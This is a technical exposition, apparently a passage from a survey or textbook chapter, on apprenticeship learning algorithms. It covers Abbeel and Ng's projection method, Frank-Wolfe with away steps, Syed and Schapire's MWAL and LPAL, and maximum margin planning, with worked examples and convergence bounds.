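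The other way needs no human help. A quadratic program finds the probabilities that bring the mixture as close as possible to μ_E, and the agent follows that mixture. The guarantee then covers the average over many runs. If the reward is in A, the mixture in the example earns 4 on average, like the expert, but each run has a one-in-three chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns 1. The guarantee may therefore not reassure a user who cares about individual runs.

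*Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) points out that a mixture that includes a weaker policy is also worse than its best member. The paper studies a setting with no expert, where the agent learns the reward only when it is time to act. Much like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the paper's algorithm repeatedly finds the reward for which the best policy in the current set scores lowest, then adds the optimal policy for that reward to the set. Once the agent knows the reward, it uses the policy in the set that scores highest. This is close to the inspection option, except that the choice depends on a known reward instead of the designer's judgment. In a grid experiment averaged over 500 random rewards, the algorithm needed four policies to reach a value for which two simpler ways of building the set needed seven and nine.

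### How many rounds it takes

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by a definite factor. Each of the k entries of a feature-expectation vector lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so any two such vectors are at most D = √k/(1 − γ) apart.

Let t be the current distance from μ̄ to μ_E. The forward solver returns the policy that scores highest under the weights μ_E − μ̄. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the new policy scores at least as high as the expert, which means that μ_new lies at least as far as μ_E in the direction from μ̄ to μ_E. The least helpful case is the one where it lies exactly level with μ_E, off to one side. Then μ̄, μ_E and μ_new form a triangle with a right angle at μ_E, in which one of the short sides is t and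 the other is at most D. The new distance is the height of this triangle, measured from μ_E to the long side, and that gives

new distance ≤ t × D/√(D² + t²)

As long as t is at least ε, the factor is at most D/√(D² + ε²), which equals √k/√(k + (1 − γ)²ε²). The starting distance is at most D, so counting the multiplications by this factor needed to bring D down to ε gives the bound. The max-margin version uses the closest of all the mixtures, which is at least as close as the projected point, so it shrinks the distance at least as much in a round that starts from the same place.

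(The printed lemma has k where this account has √k, because it bounds the length of a feature-expectation vector by k/(1 − γ). That is true but loose, and it would lead to a bound that grows with k². The later step of the proof uses √k, which is what the theorem needs.)

The bound is very conservative. With two features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it allows about 1,060 rounds, while the example took one. It is still useful because it rules out exponential growth, which Abbeel and Ng name as the danger. The bound grows only slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states, although the computation needed for each call to the forward solver does.

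### The Frank-Wolfe algorithm

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised the projection version as a case of a much older method, which Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. The set in this case is the feature expectations polytope, which contains the feature expectations of every deterministic policy (one that takes a fixed action in each state) and all their weighted averages. In the two-state example there are four deterministic policies, and the polytope is the line segment from (10, 0) to (1, 9). The function to minimise is half the squared distance to the expert:

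h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖²

Projecting μ_E directly onto the polytope is infeasible in practice because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. A 5-by-5 grid with four actions has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm only needs to find the point of the polytope that lies furthest in a given direction. At each step, it uses the gradient of h at the current point to choose the direction, finds the furthest point, and moves towards it.

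Each part of this has a counterpart in the projection method. The slope of h at x is x − μ_E, so the downhill direction is μ_E − x, which is the weight vector w. The point of the polytope furthest in that direction belongs to the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), and the forward solver finds that point without listing the others. Abbeel and Ng's λ is the best distance to move along the line to that point. As Zahavy and colleagues point out, the "projection method" belongs, despite its name, to a family of algorithms known for avoiding projections.

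The standard Frank-Wolfe theorem bounds the squared distance by 4D²/(n + 1) after n rounds, provided that some mixture matches the expert exactly. Getting within ε takes on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, without the logarithmic factor in Abbeel and Ng's bound. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) call the new bound slightly tighter in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*.

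The logarithm was never a property of the algorithm. It arises because the original proof applies the smallest guaranteed shrinkage, the one at distance ε, to every round, although the early rounds shrink the distance much faster. Squaring and inverting the triangle inequality above gives

1/(new distance)² ≥ 1/t² + 1/D²

so the quantity 1/t² grows by at least 1/D² per round, and after n rounds the distance is no more than D/√n. For two features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this allows 200 rounds where the original calculation allowed 1,060.

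The geometric picture also helps when the learner has only an estimate of μ_E. With enough trajectories the estimate is close to μ_E, but it may be a vector that no policy attains. The formula for λ can then give a step below 0 or above 1, which would make some probabilities in the mixture negative, so Zahavy and colleagues restrict the step to [0, 1].

The stopping rule can also fail when the target is unattainable. Suppose the expert goes to B and stays there, but each recorded trajectory ends after 20 steps. The estimate is (1, 7.78). Its entries add up to 8.78, while those of every real policy add up to 10. The closest mixture is (1.61, 8.39), at a distance of 0.86, so with ε = 0.5 the loop would never stop. *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants* (Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, 2015) describes the Frank-Wolfe gap, which avoids this problem when used as the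 stopping test. In this setting, the gap is the value of the newest policy minus the value of the current mixture, both under the current weights. It is an upper bound on how far h is above its minimum, and the loop already computes the quantities needed to calculate it. At (1.61, 8.39) the remaining weights are equal in A and B, so all policies have the same value, the gap is zero, and the user knows that no further improvement is possible.

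### Away steps

The error h falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving the distance to the expert takes about four times as many rounds. Many optimisation methods converge linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round and the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). Frank-Wolfe does this if the target lies strictly inside the polytope, but Zahavy and colleagues explain that this cannot be assumed here. An expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary, where convergence is slow, and an estimate of the expert's feature expectations may lie outside the polytope.

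Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi describe how, when the solution is on the boundary, the algorithm zig-zags between the corners of the face that contains it, and each step makes less progress than the last. The two-state example is too small to show this because its polytope is only a segment. Suppose instead that an MDP has three deterministic policies with feature expectations (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 5), and that the expert is at (5, 0), halfway between the first two. If the algorithm starts from the third policy, it has to remove that policy from the mixture completely, but an ordinary step can only reduce the policy's weight by moving part of the way towards one of the other two.

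The remedy, which Wolfe proposed in 1970, is the away step. In each round the algorithm also finds the policy already in the mixture that lies furthest in the wrong direction. If moving away from that policy would give a steeper descent than moving towards the new one, the algorithm shifts probability from it to the other policies in the mixture, in proportion to their current probabilities. If the best step would reduce the policy's probability to zero or below, the algorithm drops that policy from the mixture.

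The distances to the expert in the three-policy example show the effect. (Where the two kinds of step promise equal progress, as in round 3, the calculation takes the ordinary one.)

| Round | Projection version | With away steps | Max-margin version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.32 | |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.46 | |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.04 | |

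After five rounds, the projection version still gives the unwanted third policy a probability of 20%. The away step in round 4 cuts it to less than 1%.

With away steps, Zahavy and colleagues obtain the first linear rate that they know of for apprenticeship learning. The error after n rounds is at most its starting value times exp(−ρn), where

ρ = (1 − γ)²C² / (8k)

C is the facial distance of the polytope, the smallest distance between any face and the convex hull of the vertices not on that face. It is positive for every polytope, so convergence is always eventually linear. Methods that update the reward weights with an online learning rule, such as Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights, instead need on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

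Nobody knows C for a realistic problem, and with an exponential number of corners it could be tiny. Zahavy and colleagues leave bounding it in terms of the MDP to future work. The theorem's guarantee can be weak even for a regular shape such as a cube. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi show that the corresponding quantity for a cube with sides of length 1 is 1/√k. If the feature expectations of 64 features filled a cube, ρ would be 1/(8k²), and the theorem would guarantee only that the squared distance falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 33,000 rounds. At moderate accuracy, the older 1/n guarantee would be stronger. The case for away steps therefore depends more on their performance in practice than on the theorem.

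The max-margin version in the table finds the best mixture of all the policies on the list in every round, so it discards a bad policy as soon as it has the right ones to replace it. This is the fully corrective form of Frank-Wolfe, and Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi prove that it also converges linearly. Abbeel and Ng's original quadratic-program version therefore already had the faster rate, given an exact forward solver and a known μ_E. The simpler projection version avoids the quadratic program but loses this rate, although the program has only k + 1 unknowns and usually takes little computation compared with solving an MDP.

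In Abbeel and Ng's comparison on a large grid with 64 features, the two versions nevertheless converged at similar speeds over 30 iterations, with the projection version slightly ahead. Thirty iterations may have been too few for a linear rate to appear. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi cite a lower bound of order 1/n for every method that adds one corner per iteration, which applies as long as the number of iterations does not exceed the number of dimensions, here 64.

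### Tests of the away steps

Zahavy and colleagues compared the plain and away-step versions on two small problems, with ten runs of each. The first was a 5-by-5 grid with one rewarding square, which sent the agent back to the start. In each of 100 rounds, they ran Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, for 300 steps to find a policy, then simulated 300 trajectories of 50 steps to estimate its feature expectations. The second was a simulated three-lane highway with one other car in view, where the features were speed, collisions and driving off the road. There they ran 50 rounds, each with 1,000 steps of Q-learning and 1,000 trajectories of 40 steps.

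The paper plots the distance to the expert on a logarithmic scale and reports a clear advantage for away steps on both problems, but gives no figures for its size. The comparison omits the max-margin version, although it is the natural competitor.

The forward solver in these tests was far from exact. The grid has 100 combinations of square and action, so if a step of Q-learning means a single update, each combination received about three updates per round. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that the policies and estimates were not necessarily accurate, and they found that the advantage of away steps grew as they spent more computation on both. This result fits the theory, which assumes exact answers, and suggests that away steps may help little when the forward solver is poor.

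They analyse one source of this error, the noise in the learner's simulated feature expectations. A stochastic form of Frank-Wolfe keeps the 1/n rate if the number of simulated trajectories per round grows with the square of the round number. Round 100 then needs about a hundred times as many trajectories as round 10, so the simulation can require a lot of computation.

Away steps add almost no computation to a round, because the algorithm only searches the short list of policies already in the mixture. They don't reduce the rest of the round's computation, because the algorithm must still call the forward solver every time, if only to check whether an ordinary step would be better. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* attributes the heavy computation of Abbeel and Ng's method on large MDPs to these repeated calls.

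## The game-theoretic variant and doing better than the expert

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations cannot do much better than the expert, even when the expert is poor. Syed and Schapire avoid this limit by telling the learner whether each feature is good or bad, which the designer often already knows.

Suppose the expert in the two-state example again has feature expectations (4, 6), and the designer knows that the reward comes only from being in B and is never negative. The designer can then keep only the feature for B. The expert and any learner that matches it score 6 on this feature. Going to B and staying there scores 9, so it is at least as good as the expert's policy under every reward the designer considers possible. Finding such a policy is ordinary planning when there is a single feature of known sign, but with several such features the learner needs a way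 to improve on the expert without knowing how the features trade off.

### The objective

Syed and Schapire set this up as a game between the learner, who chooses a policy (possibly a mixed one), and an imaginary opponent, who chooses the reward weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert. The best result the learner can guarantee is

v* = max over π, min over w, of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

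Zahavy and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng's problem has the same form and differs only in which weights the opponent may choose. If the opponent may choose any w of length at most 1 (the Euclidean ball), the learner's worst-case shortfall is its distance from the expert, as in the previous section, so a departure in any direction increases the shortfall.

Syed and Schapire allow only weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1 (the simplex). A weighted average is never below its smallest entry, so the opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest:

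min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ_E) = min over i of [μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ]

The learner now loses only by falling behind on some feature, and it pays nothing for getting ahead.

The value v* is never negative, because the learner could always follow the expert's own policy. It is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature at once. With only the feature for B, v* is 9 − 6 = 3. With both features it is zero, because discounted time in A and B always adds up to 10, so any policy that gains on one feature loses on the other. The game then returns (4, 6), as matching does. Nonnegative weights therefore help only when the learner can improve on all the features together.

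### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

One could solve the game as a linear program over mixed policies, but it would need a variable for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire instead adapt an algorithm by Freund and Schapire for very large games, and they call the result MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning). It works as follows:

1. Estimate μ_E, fix the number of rounds T, and give all k features equal weight.
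2. Run the forward solver on the reward w·φ(s).
3. Work out the feature expectations μ of the policy it finds.
4. Rescale the learner's lead on each feature to a number between 0 and 1: xᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4.
5. Multiply each wᵢ by β to the power xᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T rounds are complete, then return the mixed policy that gives each policy found a probability of 1/T.

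Since β is below 1, a feature on which the latest policy did well loses weight relative to one on which it did badly. Improvement on the features where that policy did badly therefore counts for more in choosing the next one.

In the two-state example with both features and the expert at (4, 6), the weights start equal, so all policies are worth the same. If the solver first returns the policy of staying in A, its leads are 6 on A and −6 on B, and the update shifts weight to B. In the next two rounds the solver returns the policy of going to B, whose leads are −3 and 3. After the third round the leads on each feature sum to zero, the weights are equal again, and the cycle can restart. One policy in three stays in A and two in three go to B, which is the mixture that the projection algorithm found.

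The guarantee follows from a short argument. The policy found in each round is the best one for that round's weights, so under those weights it leads the expert by at least v*. Freund and Schapire's result says that the opponent's changing weights do almost as well, on average, as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. No fixed weights can therefore push the learner's average lead much below v*. Since the average of the policies' feature expectations is the mixture's own vector,

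V(mixture) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

for any true weights in the simplex. There is no upper limit to match.

### How many rounds it takes

The opponent's shortfall against the best fixed weights is called regret. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) gives Freund and Schapire's bound on it, which is 2√(T ln k) when all the losses lie between 0 and 1. With features between 0 and 1, a lead lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so undoing the rescaling multiplies the regret by 2/(1 − γ). Dividing by T and setting the result equal to ε gives

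T = 16 ln k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

The better of the two bounds for matching in the previous section is k/((1 − γ)²ε²). Increasing the number of features k from 10 to 1,000 multiplies that bound by 100 and the new bound by 3.

The constants matter when there are few features, though. With two features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formulas give about 1,110 rounds for the game and 200 for matching. They are nearly equal at 64 features, the number in Abbeel and Ng's grid, and at 1,000 the game needs about a ninth as many. A tighter regret bound would lower the crossing point. (Syed and Schapire's own theorem asks for 9 ln k / (2(1 − γ)²ε′²) rounds, with ε′ at most a third of ε. The proof in Syed (2010), *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, supports only a number 16 times as large, because it drops a factor of 4 when it undoes the rescaling. The growth with ln k is unaffected.)

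Zahavy and colleagues attribute the game's weaker dependence on k to how the two methods measure error. The game controls the largest shortfall on any single feature, while matching controls the Euclidean distance, which adds up errors over all k features. Knowing the signs does not explain the difference, because a designer who knows none of them can give the algorithm every feature together with its negation, which adds at most ln 2 ≈ 0.7 to ln k. The simple 1/T mixture does not explain it either. Syed gives a version of matching, the Blackwell algorithm, that also returns a plain average of its policies, and its bound still grows with k.

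### What the signs buy

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection algorithm in a simulator of a three-lane highway. The three features were for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, each scaled so that a higher value is better.

| Expert | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
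| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert drives slowly and aims for other cars and the grass. A sensible driver beats it on all three features, so v* is positive and the learner can ignore the demonstration. The fast expert is harder to improve on because all the true weight might be on speed. The learner therefore has to keep the top speed, and at that speed it cannot avoid every car.

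The last row uses no demonstrations. Setting μ_E to zero makes the algorithm look for the policy with the best worst-case value. In the two-state example, the learner would divide its discounted time equally between A and B, which guarantees a value of 5 whichever state is rewarded. This answer depends on the units of the features, a problem Syed discusses at length. If the designer halved the numbers that describe B, the learner would spend 3.33 of its discounted time in A and 6.67 in B to equalize the two scores, although the task had not changed.

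Getting a feature's sign wrong does more damage than choosing its units poorly. Suppose the designer keeps only the feature for B, as before, but the true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. The game still sends the learner to B, so it earns 1 in total while the expert earns 4. A learner that matched the expert on the same feature would also have earned 4, because a total of 6 in B leaves a total of 4 in A. Matching protects the learner whichever sign is correct, and a learner that uses the game loses that protection but can do better than the expert.

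Syed and Schapire's theorem also covers rewards outside the permitted set. Let ε_R be the largest gap, in any state, between the true reward and the closest permitted one. The guarantee weakens by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). If the reward is 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B, ε_R is 0.05 and the guarantee weakens by 1, which still ensures a lead of at least 2 over the expert (the actual lead is 2.7). With the sign reversed, ε_R is 1 and the guarantee weakens by 20. Every policy's total lies between 0 and 10, so the guarantee then rules out no policy.

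They advise including the negation of any feature whose sign is uncertain. Syed proves that the learner must then match the expert exactly on that feature. This is a reasonable precaution, but a single such pair also forces v* to zero. The objective then has the same value whether the learner copies the expert or beats it on all the other features, since the smallest lead is zero in both cases.

### The linear-programming version

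Syed and colleagues later found a way to solve the same game with one linear program of manageable size. Its variables are visit frequencies instead of policies, where x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The frequencies have to balance. Visits to a state must equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted flow from other visits:

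Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a)

where the second sum runs over all s′ and a. Syed and colleagues prove that any nonnegative x that satisfies these equations is the visit count of a stationary policy. The division that converts a mixed policy into a stationary one also recovers this policy from x. The program, which they call LPAL, is:

- Maximise z
- subject to z ≤ Σ φᵢ(s) x(s, a) − μ_E,ᵢ for every feature i
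- and the flow equations, with every x(s, a) ≥ 0

The largest possible z is v*. With only the feature for B, the solution to the two-state example is one switch out of A, 9 discounted stays in B and z = 3. The output is a single stationary policy, so the user doesn't have to pick a policy at random at the start. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still uses this set of visit frequencies, and measures a policy's shortfall under a given reward as the difference between its value and that of the best point in the set.

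For the timing tests, Syed and colleagues used grids in which 30% of moves did not go as intended and each feature marked one region. They gave every algorithm the exact feature expectations of an optimal expert and recorded how many seconds each took to reach 95% of the expert's value, averaged over ten trials. The two MWAL columns differ in the forward solver.

| Grid | Features | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | LPAL |
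|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.43 | 5.78 | 1.46 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61.37 | 35.33 | 8.62 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,320.71 | 1,402.10 | 11.14 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,873.93 | 1,469.56 | 588.60 |

LPAL was faster than MWAL in every test, but the speedup of two orders of magnitude that Syed and colleagues highlight depends on having very many features. With 64 features, LPAL was between 2.5 and 7 times as fast as the better MWAL version, and its advantage was smallest on the largest grid. Syed and colleagues also tried MWAL with a linear program as its forward solver, which lets MWAL return a stationary policy too, but this took more than eight hours on the largest grid. LPAL needs every transition probability written out, whereas MWAL can use any forward solver, including one that learns from a simulator.

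Speed turned out not to be the only difference. In a second driving test, each of three experts was the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. Syed and colleagues then scored the learned policies on 10,000 random sets of weights:

| Expert is best at | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

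(Weights that add up to 1 could not give an average above 6.7 here, so the random weights were presumably larger. The comparison within each row still holds.)

MWAL and LPAL have the same guarantee, which in this test is only that they match the expert's value. Each of the three experts already does as well as possible on at least one feature, so no policy can beat it on every feature and v* is zero. LPAL may therefore stop at any policy that does at least as well as the expert on every feature. MWAL does better than its theorem requires, as it did in the first test, where it had half the fast expert's collision rate.

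Syed's explanation is that MWAL tends towards a lexicographic optimum, which raises the smallest lead as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. He proves this for games in which the leads at that optimum are all different, but only conjectures that it explains the driving results. The conjecture is plausible because the multiplicative update never reduces a weight to exactly zero. Even when nearly all the weight is on speed, the forward solver still scores the fast policy that hits fewer cars slightly higher.

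## Maximum margin planning: learning costs for a planner

The methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire return policies for the MDP in which the expert acted, but a mobile robot has to work on new terrain, where the map, start and goal are all different. Such robots usually already have a planner, which takes a cost for every cell of a map and finds the lowest-cost route to the goal. Maximum margin planning (MMP), introduced by Ratliff and colleagues, therefore learns a rule that turns a cell's features into a cost. It aims to make the planner's lowest-cost routes resemble routes that a person has demonstrated.

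Each training example is a map with known features in every cell, such as elevation, slope or vegetation, and a route that the teacher chose between two points. A cell with features φ costs w·φ, with the same weights w on every map. The cost of a route p is w·f(p), where f(p) is the sum of the features of its cells. Maximum margin planning also handles MDPs with random transitions, using expected visit counts in place of routes. The method is a form of structured prediction, the branch of supervised learning in which each answer has connected parts, such as a route or a parsed sentence. The learned costs only have to make the planner produce the teacher's route, so the method does not assume that the teacher was minimising them.

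### A margin that grows with the loss

The loss L(p) measures how far a route p departs from the demonstration. The simplest choice is the number of cells on p that the teacher did not visit. Other losses also work, as long as they are never negative and add up over states and actions. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed version, which assigns little loss to routes that run close to the demonstration.

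MMP asks the demonstration to be cheaper than every other route by at least that route's loss:

w·f(demonstration) ≤ w·f(p) − L(p) for every route p

A route that leaves the demonstrated one for a single cell needs to cost only 1 more than it, while a route with 50 cells outside the demonstration needs to cost 50 more. Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program instead requires the same margin over every other policy.

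Suppose the demonstration crosses four road cells, and the only alternative is a shortcut across two grass cells. The teacher visited neither of the grass cells, so the loss of the shortcut is 2. The constraint is 4w_road ≤ 2w_grass − 2, or

w_grass ≥ 2w_road + 1

Like the earlier methods, MMP has to limit the scale of the weights, which it does by penalizing large ones. The shortest weight vector that satisfies the constraint is (−0.4, 0.2), where the first entry is the road weight. The demonstration then has a cost of −1.6 and the shortcut has a cost of 0.4, a difference of exactly 2.

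A shortest-path planner fails if road has a negative cost, because driving back and forth along the road would lower the total without limit. A*, the search algorithm that Ratliff and colleagues use, needs strictly positive costs. If every cost must be at least 0.1, the answer becomes (0.1, 1.2). The demonstration now costs 0.4 and the shortcut 2.4, so the difference is still 2.

There are several ways to keep the costs positive. When no feature is negative, Ratliff and colleagues suggest resetting any negative weight to zero, but this still allows costs of zero, so a path can contain loops that add nothing to its total cost. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) instead requires every cost in the training examples to exceed a fixed positive constant. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), which uses a similar margin to train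 a car's planner, multiplies each weight by a positive factor at every step, so weights that start positive stay positive.

In this example, the floor determines how the planner behaves on new maps. With the weights (0.1, 1.2), the planner would take a detour of up to 23 road cells to avoid two grass cells. With a floor of 0.5, the weights become (0.5, 2) and the limit drops to seven road cells. The demonstration shows only that the teacher prefers four road cells to two grass cells.

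A second map can supply the missing information. Suppose the teacher crosses two grass cells on this map instead of taking a ten-cell road detour, which has a loss of 10. The new constraint is 2w_grass ≤ 10w_road − 10, and the smallest weights satisfying both constraints are (2, 5). The floor no longer matters, and the planner avoids two grass cells only if the road detour is shorter than five cells.

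### Slack and the objective

With many demonstrations, there may be no weights that satisfy every constraint. MMP therefore gives each example i a slack variable ζᵢ, which is the amount by which its constraints may fall short, and solves a quadratic program:

- Minimise (1/N) Σ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²
- subject to w·f(demonstrationᵢ) ≤ w·f(p) − Lᵢ(p) + ζᵢ for every route p on map i

N is the number of examples, and λ sets how much small weights matter relative to small violations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the slack as an advantage over Abbeel and Ng's program when the expert is imperfect, because that program may then return only zero weights.

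The choice of λ can change the route. In the one-map example with a floor of 0.1, the weights stay at (0.1, 1.2) for λ up to about 1.67. For larger values, the solution has some slack, and the cost of grass falls to 2/λ until it reaches the floor. Once λ passes 10, two grass cells cost less than four road cells, and the planner takes the shortcut that the teacher avoided.

The objective has a unique minimum because it penalizes long weight vectors. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) correctly presents MMP as a way to obtain a unique solution in inverse reinforcement learning, but this does not mean that the demonstrations fit only one set of costs.

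The number of routes on a map grows exponentially with its size, so nobody can list all the constraints. However, if the tightest constraint for an example holds, the others hold too. The tightest one belongs to the route with the lowest value of cost minus loss. At the minimum, each slack variable equals the violation of this constraint, and substituting it into the objective removes the constraints altogether:

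R(w) = (1/N) Σ [w·f(demonstrationᵢ) − min over p of (w·f(p) − Lᵢ(p))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

This is called the hinge form, after the hinge loss of support vector machines. The expression in square brackets is never negative, because the demonstration is one of the routes p and has zero loss.

It is also an upper bound on the loss of p̂, the route that the planner would choose. This route costs no more than the demonstration, so w·f(demonstration) − w·f(p̂) is at least zero, and adding L(p̂) gives at least L(p̂). The bracket is the largest value of this sum over all routes. Minimising R therefore lowers a bound on the number of wrong cells, which is useful because the number itself jumps as the weights change and is hard to minimise directly.

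A designer who knows the terrain can build that knowledge into the learning problem. Ratliff and colleagues suggest pulling the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero, or requiring one area to cost at least twice as much as another. The designer can also give known bad cells a higher loss, which forces a wide margin over any route that crosses them.

### Loss-augmented planning

Loss-augmented planning subtracts each cell's loss from its cost before planning, so that the planner can find the route with the lowest cost minus loss. The subtraction lowers the cost of cells away from the demonstration, so this route is the strongest competitor to the demonstration. *Learning to Search* compares the subtraction to a handicap that makes the learner try harder during training.

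The hinge form has kinks wherever the strongest competitor changes, and at a kink there is no gradient. Ratliff and colleagues use the subgradient method, which extends gradient descent to convex functions of this kind:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. On each map, compute the cost of every cell and subtract its loss.
3. Run the planner on these reduced costs to find the competitor p*.
4. Average f(demonstration) − f(p*) over the maps and add λw. Call the result g.
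5. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size, and restore any cost that has fallen below the floor.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

Each round lowers the cost of features that are more common on the demonstration than on the competitor and raises the cost of features that are more common on the competitor.

The one-map example shows what the subtraction does, using a step size of 0.1 and a λ small enough to ignore. At w = 0, after the subtraction, road cells cost 0 and grass cells cost −1, so the shortcut is the competitor. The difference in features is (4, −2), and the step gives weights of (−0.4, 0.2), which is the exact answer without the floor. With the floor, the weights become (0.1, 0.2), and each further round adds 0.2 to the cost of grass.

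After the second round, a grass cell costs 0.4. The shortcut now costs 0.8 and the road 0.4, so an ordinary planner would already follow the teacher, and an algorithm without loss augmentation would stop. But subtracting the shortcut's loss of 2 lowers its cost to −1.2, so the updates continue until the weights reach (0.1, 1.2) in the sixth round.

In the second round the loss-augmented cost of a grass cell is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, although its ordinary cost is positive. This is harmless with only two routes, but on a map where the planner can revisit cells, it would make the planner loop endlessly, just as a negative road cost would. To protect the planner during training, a floor on the costs therefore has to hold after the loss is subtracted.

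Ratliff and colleagues also turn the constraints into a compact quadratic program that needs no planner inside the loop. They do this by adding a variable for each state that represents the cost of reaching the goal from there. The program has roughly one constraint for every state-action pair in every example, so a 1,000-by-1,000 map with eight moves per cell adds about 8 million constraints. They report that MMP with a fast planner often quickly solves path-planning problems too large for a general solver to represent.

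### Convergence and regret

The term (λ/2)‖w‖² makes the objective strongly convex, which means that it rises at least as fast as a parabola around its minimum. Assume also that no subgradient near the minimum is longer than C, and that the step size α is constant and at most 1/λ. Then the squared distance from the weights to the best weights after t rounds is at most

(1 − αλ)ᵗ × (starting squared distance) + αC²/λ

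The first term converges linearly but the second does not shrink, so the theorem guarantees only that the weights reach a region around the minimum. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the weights converge to the minimum itself, but at a slower rate.

The region can be large. In the one-map example without the floor, take λ = 1 and α = 0.1. C is about 4.5, so the region has a radius of 1.4, while the starting point is only 0.45 from the answer. Reducing the radius to 0.1 would require a step size of 0.0005, and the first term would then take about 2,000 rounds to fall by a factor of 2.7. The algorithm actually reaches the answer in its first step and then moves around near it. The objective can rise from one round to the next because the steps are fixed in advance.

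The second theorem is about online learning, where maps arrive one at a time. The learner chooses weights, plans a route and then sees the correct one. If some weight vector w* satisfies every margin constraint on all n maps, and each cell's feature vector has length at most 1, the theorem limits the total loss over the n maps to

‖w*‖ × √(n(1 + ln n))

This bound requires setting λ using n and ‖w*‖, which would not normally be known. With λ set this way, the average loss per map tends to zero as the number of maps grows. The upper bound on the average loss for 10,000 maps is about a seventh of the bound for 100.

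But the condition on the features is too weak. Every cell in the road example has a feature vector of length 1, and w* has length 0.45, so the bound for a single map is 0.45. A learner that starts with zero weights may still take the shortcut, which has a loss of 2. The standard result behind the theorem needs a limit on the subgradient, and therefore on the difference D between the total features of two routes. The corrected bound is proportional to D‖w*‖, which is at least the largest loss that any route on the maps can have. Ratliff and colleagues say that their regret does not depend on the size of the policy, but if the loss counts cells, longer routes do weaken the bound. The bound still grows with n at the same rate.

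*(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) removes the requirement that perfect weights exist. The bound then includes the total slack that the best weights would need on the same maps. The paper also gives a guarantee for new maps, provided that they come independently from the same distribution as the training maps. The guarantee would not cover a robot that trains in farmland and then drives in a desert. With probability 1 − δ, the expected loss of the average weight vector is at most the average hinge term during training plus √((2/T) ln(1/δ)), where T is the number of training maps. For losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the extra term is about 0.08 with 1,000 maps and 95% confidence.

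All these results assume that the planner finds the best route. The 2007 paper shows that the method tolerates certain errors in the subgradient, but concedes that an approximate planner makes errors of a different kind.

### Satellite images and laser ranges

Ratliff and colleagues tested MMP on outdoor maps divided into cells. They used A* to plan routes, with each move going to one of the eight neighbouring cells. They squared the slack and adjusted for the length of each route.

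The features in the first experiment came from one satellite image, whose colours were sorted into five classes. Blurred copies were added so that a cell's features also recorded what was nearby. A teacher drew a route that followed a road, and the costs learned from this one example made the planner follow roads in a separate region. For a second behaviour, the teacher drew a route that leaves the road quickly and continues under the cover of trees, as Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues describe on their project page, *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*. The planner then kept to the trees in the new region. The paper shows both results as pictures, without measurements, so they demonstrate only that the same features can support opposite behaviours.

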